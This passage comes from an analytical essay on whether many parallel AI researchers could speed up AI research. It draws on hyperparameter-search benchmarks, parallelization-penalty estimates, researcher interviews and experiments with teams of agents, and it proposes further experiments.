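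A sweep for fitting a trend needs less waiting, because the grids at different sizes don't depend on one another. Even so, Li, Zheng and colleagues couldn't have started all 3,700 runs at once, because they first compared two ways of ending the learning-rate schedule, found that the usual one distorted the results, and used the other in later experiments. Waiting can also reduce the number of runs a test needs. They used 120 runs to map the loss around their test case, but a team that already has a formula could try just a few settings near its prediction.

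The full-size run comes last because its settings depend on all the earlier stages. If the trend does not hold at that size, the team may find out only after using most of its compute.

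## What the results imply for parallel AI labor

Hyperparameter search is a small part of AI research. Comparisons of parallel and sequential search matter for parallel AI labor only if extra trials can also replace waiting for earlier results in other kinds of research, and if AI workers can either provide those trials or do without them.

### Why more researchers may not mean faster research

In many models of automated AI research, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), once AI does all the work, even the current pace of efficiency improvements would make the automated research workforce 100 times as large. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares this to population growth, because the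 number of AI researchers would stay fixed without such improvements.

Trammell objects that the standard models put no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. A factory that doubles all its inputs can make twice as much, but two research teams that discover the same algorithm have produced only one algorithm. Extra researchers therefore help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

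Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run many of the tests at once. Trammell calls tools like this parallelization technology. In his model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the technology for using it in parallel. There are three cases:

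1. Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows. The limit never matters, and the standard models are right.
2. It improves faster than technology in general but more slowly than research effort. Progress still explodes, but later.
3. It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

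Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, but that could change if their number suddenly multiplies. Serial depth would then be one obstacle, because more chips let a company run more experiments at once but don't shorten any of them. Coordination would be another. However, AI researchers can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so Trammell expects automation to bring a large one-time improvement.

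Other economists are more optimistic. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth became explosive within six years. They found that bottlenecks don't change this if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. But Trammell's limit would remain even after AI had taken over every research task.

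### SlowCorp and AutomatedCorp

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 online essay, compares three imaginary companies. Each uses the same total amount of computing, equal to one H100 chip running for 10 million years.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
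| Their quality | The median at today's leading AI companies | Similar to a leading company that has hired quickly | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. The essay's guess is that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar or larger, so someone who accepts that guess should expect AutomatedCorp to progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp. The essay's best guess is 20 times.

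The comparison has to allow for the parallelization penalty, the loss from dividing work among more people. A common model assumes that n times as many workers make progress n^λ times as fast, where λ is between 0 and 1. The author assumes λ is roughly 0.7 for the step from 800 to 4,000 workers and 0.3 for the step from 4,000 to 200,000. Each step then gives about a threefold speedup, since 5^0.7 ≈ 3.1 and 50^0.3 ≈ 3.2. With λ = 0.4, which is also a harsh penalty, 50 times as many workers make progress about five times as fast (50^0.4 ≈ 4.8).

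On these assumptions, most of AutomatedCorp's advantage comes from faster and better thinking, while the extra copies contribute a factor of 3 to 5. The essay therefore supports having fast AI researchers more strongly than having many of them.

People may also underestimate SlowCorp, because no real company has had to organize research around a ratio of 625,000 chips per researcher. A company that had always worked with that ratio would probably have automated its hyperparameter sweeps long ago and designed its experiments to finish in hours. If SlowCorp would do better than people expect, the argument for a large speedup at AutomatedCorp is weaker.

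### The case for a parallel search

The opposing view is that AI research may have much less serial depth than it seems, because researchers can test ideas on small models. If a short run of a small model shows roughly how well a new architecture will work in a large one, a company could test thousands of architectures at once and scale up only the best. The tuning results give this view some support. The Step Law formulas, fitted to smaller runs, predicted settings that gave a one-billion-parameter model a loss within 0.09% of the lowest found.

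Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They said the main constraint on small experiments is usually the time it takes to write the code. AI programmers could save most of that time, so companies could run many more small experiments.

But some ideas work only in large models. One interviewee noted that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2 even though it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. If so, a parallel search on GPT-2-sized models would have rejected one of the most important techniques of the following years.

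*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* suggests a way around this: aim for a smaller final model, so that more experiments can be close to its size. AutomatedCorp might have to train that model with about 1,000 times less compute, which the article equates to losing a little over four years of algorithmic progress. That could be worthwhile if research at the smaller scale is many times faster.

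### The inference, premise by premise

The argument from hyperparameter search to AI research in general needs four premises:

1. In hyperparameter search, one large round can match many small ones if it contains enough extra trials.
2. The number of extra trials is affordable.
3. Researchers in other areas could also list the options for later steps before they know the results of earlier ones.
4. AI workers can provide the extra trials, or make them unnecessary.

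If all four premises are true, parallel AI labor can replace most of the steps that now depend on one another. The benchmarks support the first premise well. Random search eventually matched every adaptive program in the Black-Box Optimization Challenge, though some comparisons took thousands of trials. The other three premises are less certain.

### What it costs to replace rounds

Programs in the challenge had to propose eight trials at a time because, as *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* explains, industrial users often care more about elapsed time than total computing time. The winner used 16 rounds of 8 trials, and random search needed 15,512 trials to match it. A company that wanted the same result in one round would therefore need 121 times as many trials and 1,939 times as many machines running at once (15,512 instead of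 8), but it would finish in one-sixteenth of the time.

Replacing adaptive trials with random ones takes far less compute at the rate Jamieson and Talwalkar found on 117 datasets, where random search at twice the speed ranked ahead of Bayesian optimization. At that rate, 256 random trials would replace 128 adaptive ones. They could all run at once on 256 machines, 32 times as many as the adaptive search uses.

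These figures imply values of λ, the exponent in the parallelization penalty. If 32 times as many machines make a search 16 times as fast, λ is log 16 / log 32 = 0.8. The table lists λ for other results on parallel search.

| Comparison | Machines multiplied by | Time divided by | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round instead of 16, at the challenge winner's rate | 1,939 | 16 | 0.37 |
| One round instead of 16, at twice the trials | 32 | 16 | 0.80 |
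| Batches of up to 16 instead of single trials, in simulated chemistry experiments | 16 | 11.9 | 0.89 |
| ASHA on the easier image task | 25 | 10 | 0.72 |
| SkyPilot's agent compared with a one-GPU agent | 16 | 1.5 to 3 | 0.15 to 0.40 |

These values are rough. The 0.37 is probably too low as a measure of feedback alone, because random search also lacks the winner's surrogate model, and a better single-round design would need fewer trials than random search. The 0.80 may be too high, because it comes from average ranks on datasets where the methods were nearly tied. The last row compares only single runs. Even so, most of the values are at least as high as the 0.3 that the AutomatedCorp comparison assumes for a large workforce.

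The table also suggests that a company should rarely want to remove every round. In the chemistry experiments, cutting the number of rounds from 100 to about 8 required roughly a third more trials. Removing the remaining few rounds adds far more trials when the problem is hard.

### More thinking without more chips

The fourth premise is the weakest. In every row of the table, the searcher saves time by adding machines to run trials, but AI labor adds researchers' thinking. A company that gets a thousand more AI researchers through better algorithms still has the same number of chips for its experiments.

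A company with a fixed number of busy chips can't save time by running more trials in place of using feedback. With eight machines, the 15,512 random trials would take as long as 1,939 rounds, about 121 times as long as the winner's 16. Even if a search without feedback needed only twice as many trials as the winner, it would take as long as 32 rounds.

AI researchers also need chips to run on. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an OpenAI announcement that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If those chips would otherwise have run experiments, adding AI researchers reduces the number of trials.

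Extra thinking can still speed up the work around an experiment. Suppose one step of a project takes four days of design, coding and analysis and six days of training. If AI researchers did their part instantly, the step would take six days instead of ten, a speedup of 1.67, no matter how many of them there were. To go faster, they would have to use fewer, shorter or smaller training runs.

The interviews published by Forethought concerned almost exactly this case. In March 2024, the interviewers asked the researchers to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee and that each copy thought 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much cognitive labor. The company had enough chips to run the copies, but its compute for experiments and training grew only at the usual rate. Most of the researchers named the running time of experiments as the main bottleneck. These are their estimates:

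| Researcher | Speedup of AI progress | Gain from better-designed experiments | Gain from running experiments at smaller scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times | 15% | 5% |
| 2 | 3.3 times | Some | More than from removing all bugs |
| 3 | 20 times | 2 to 4 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | 2 to 5 times | "Massive" |
| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 10% to 15% | 15% to 20% |

The last two columns refer only to the experimental part of a project. Researcher 2 thought that removing all bugs would make that part 1.5 to 2 times as fast.

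The disagreement is mostly about how much a clever researcher can get out of a fixed number of chips. One interviewee thought good researchers already choose experiments nearly as well as possible, because noise in the results limits how well anyone can choose. Another thought a few experiments provide most of the value, and AI researchers might pick more of those.

If the 900-fold increase had consisted entirely of extra workers, overall speedups of 2 and 20 would correspond to exponents of 0.10 and 0.44. These are lower than most of the values for hyperparameter search, as one would expect if much of the speedup in hyperparameter search comes from chips. But the sample was only five people, whom the interviewers found through their contacts, and they answered before agents could run a research project on their own.

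### Whether labor can replace compute

Economists describe this disagreement with the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, more labor can make up for a shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits progress. The table shows how research output changes in a standard formula when labor grows 100-fold and compute stays fixed, assuming both inputs start out equally important.

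| Elasticity of substitution | Research output multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| Close to 0 | 1 |

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their first model, which treats all research compute alike, labor and compute are strong substitutes. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period. If companies had needed the two in fixed proportions, they would have spent a growing share of their budgets on staff, but they didn't.

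Their second model counts the experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. Those experiments became more expensive as the models grew, but companies kept paying for them. In this model the elasticity is close to 0, so extra labor would achieve almost nothing without extra compute. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers need experiments close to full size. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

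*Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* reports that the programs in the challenge had at most 640 seconds of computing time to choose their 128 trials on each problem. With that little time to choose, the winner matched 15,512 random trials, 121 times as many. This implies that it takes many more chips to make up for fewer rounds, but also that choosing trials well can replace a great many chips.

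However, the winner's program needed the results of earlier rounds to make those choices. More thinking can save compute without changing the number of rounds. Savings that need no extra rounds come from prior knowledge, such as the warm starts that raised one team's factor from 81 to 219.

Once a program chooses experiments well, spending more time on the choice may help less. On the Bayesmark problems, allowing a hundred times as much time to choose trials would probably not produce another factor of 121, because the winner's scores were already close to the best known. AI research is presumably much further from its limits, but nobody has measured how quickly the returns to better choices decline in that field.

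### Why research may need more rounds

A hyperparameter search starts with a list of settings and a range for each. Much of the progress in research comes from changing the list. In the dashcam search, for example, no number of trials with still-image backbones would have found the video backbone that worked best.

Research results can also change the question a team is trying to answer. A team tuning a model may discover that a bug made the code ignore half of the settings, or that switching datasets matters more than any setting. The measure of success can change too, for example when a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test. A search with a fixed score can't detect this, and a single large round would repeat the mistake in every trial.

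Dependence between decisions also multiplies the number of trials needed to test everything in one round. Suppose a project involves four decisions with ten options each. If the best option for each decision doesn't depend on the others, a team can test all 40 options in one round. If it does, testing every combination in one round takes 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 trials. The team would still need only 40 trials if it made the decisions one after another, provided that later decisions didn't change which earlier options were best.

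Real projects are probably between these extremes. SkyPilot's eight-hour autoresearch run on a small model had a chain of perhaps three or four dependent steps, and a year of work at an AI company could have a much longer one.

### Why AI researchers may need fewer

Random search is a poor model of an AI researcher because it uses no knowledge of machine learning. In the example with four decisions, a researcher who could narrow each one to two plausible options would have 2⁴ = 16 combinations to test, so one round of 16 trials would replace four rounds of ten. With three plausible options per decision, the round would need 81 trials. When the steps depend on one another, the number of trials that parallel search needs falls quickly as the researcher's judgment improves.

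Current agents have at least some of this judgment. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing time that the best human experts needed. Part of such an advantage can come from prior knowledge, which extra copies can use without waiting for one another.

AI researchers can also learn more from each trial than a surrogate model does. An agent can read the whole loss curve, notice that training became unstable after 2,000 steps and work out why. If one informative trial replaces three ordinary ones, a project needs less compute and may need fewer rounds.

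Extra thinking can help even when the next step depends on a result. While an experiment runs, other copies of the AI can write the code for the follow-up to each likely outcome, then start the right one as soon as the score arrives. This removes most of the delay between training runs, though it doesn't shorten the runs themselves.

These advantages don't automatically grow with the number of copies. Copies of one model tend to have similar ideas, so a second copy may add little to the judgment of the first.

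### Experiments with teams of agents

Some recent studies have directly measured the effect of adding agents. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave between 1 and 100 agents twelve hours to work on tasks such as writing fast code for GPUs, formalizing mathematical proofs and improving a classifier. A program scored every attempt. All agents in the main experiments used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model.

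The comparison covered three ways of using the same number of agents. In the first, the agents worked alone and only the best result counted. In the second, they formed one large team with a shared forum, where anyone could post results. In the third, they formed separate teams of ten, and only the best team's result counted.

Adding more agents that worked alone soon brought smaller gains. The first 20 agents provided 60% to 94% of the improvement that about 100 provided, depending on the task. On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried a single large team, a team of 100 did worse than a team of 64. Ten teams of ten beat the team of 100 on all four tasks, by 8% to 30%. They also scored 27% higher than 100 agents working alone, on average over 12 tasks.

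The classifier task shows how much the agents gained from each other's results. A single agent scored 52.1 on average, and the best of ten independent agents scored 69.1. A team of ten averaged 79.0 in the same twelve hours. Unlike the independent agents, the team's members could use each other's results as feedback during the run and build on what had worked.

Wang and colleagues explain the limits of independent agents with a formula. If individual scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N agents has an expected score of about μ + σ√(2 ln N). This score grows very slowly with N. On the classifier task, where σ was 11.8, going from 100 to 200 independent agents would add less than 3 points.

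Giving an agent more time on the same task didn't help much either. Its average score was 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. Two agents that shared notes for six hours used the same total time as the twelve-hour agent and scored 5.4 points higher. Parallel work clearly beat serial work here, though Wang and colleagues tested this on only one task. A stronger model might have used the second six hours better.

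How agents cooperate also affects how well they do. When one agent assigned the work and the others could communicate only through it, teams did worse than independent agents on the three tasks tested. The manager became a bottleneck because the others had to wait for it. Better parallelization technology could ease this kind of limit. The decline in the largest teams may also be partly due to the software, because their forum's index showed only new and unread posts.

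Results on the autoresearch task, which is closest to hyperparameter search, are mixed. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four parallel agents did better than one on three of four tasks, but not on autoresearch. In *AutoScientists*, agents split into three teams, for architecture, optimizer and training schedule, and needed 34 experiments to reach a loss that a single agent reached after 65. The difference comes from single runs, but if it is typical, coordinated agents can save compute as well as time.

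Agents must also be able to manage parallel work. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes a test in which agents could launch several training runs at once and check on them later. These agents spent their time debugging failed jobs and ended with worse results than agents that ran one job at a time. SkyPilot's successful run with 16 GPUs suggests that newer agents may have fewer such problems.

### Trammell's proposed experiment

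Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a well-defined research problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The results would show how large a group can get before its agents begin to duplicate work or get in each other's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast that limit can grow.

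The study by Wang and colleagues comes close, but each of their agents had its own sandbox. Adding agents therefore probably also added hardware for testing ideas. An experiment on parallel AI labor would have to vary the two separately. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly assigning different amounts of labor and experimental compute to research teams, and note that AI labor would make this cheaper than it would be with people. A full test could make four comparisons:

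| What changes | What stays the same | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | Chips for trials, total time | The value of extra thinking |
| Chips for trials | Number of agents, total time | The value of extra trials |
| How often agents see results | Agents, chips, total time | The value of more rounds |
| Whether agents can share notes | Agents, chips, total time | The value of coordination |

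The third comparison would work like the batch experiments in hyperparameter search. Agents could submit as many trials as usual but would receive scores only one, four or sixteen times during the run.

Trammell also wants to separate the declining value of extra agents from the growing difficulty of the problem. Suppose that 100 agents cut training time by 20% in a day, and one agent cuts it by 5%. The difference could be this small because the agents duplicated each other's work, or only because the later improvements were harder to find. Letting the single agent continue until it also reaches 20% separates the two explanations, since both sides will then have solved equally difficult problems. If that takes ten days, the 100 agents were ten times as fast, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.5.

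The experiment would also need to rerun every winning configuration with different random seeds on identical chips, because larger groups make more attempts and so get more lucky scores. The task should differ from the public NanoGPT contests, whose solutions the agents may remember from training. Groups that mix different models would show how much the similarity of copies matters.

Companies could get a rough answer much sooner. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Finished projects could provide another test. For example, Karpathy's agent kept 20 edits after 700 experiments, and a researcher could apply each edit separately to the original script in a single round of 20 runs. If the separate gains added up to roughly the full improvement, the edits didn't depend on one another.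 This test wouldn't show whether the agent could have thought of all 20 edits without seeing any results.
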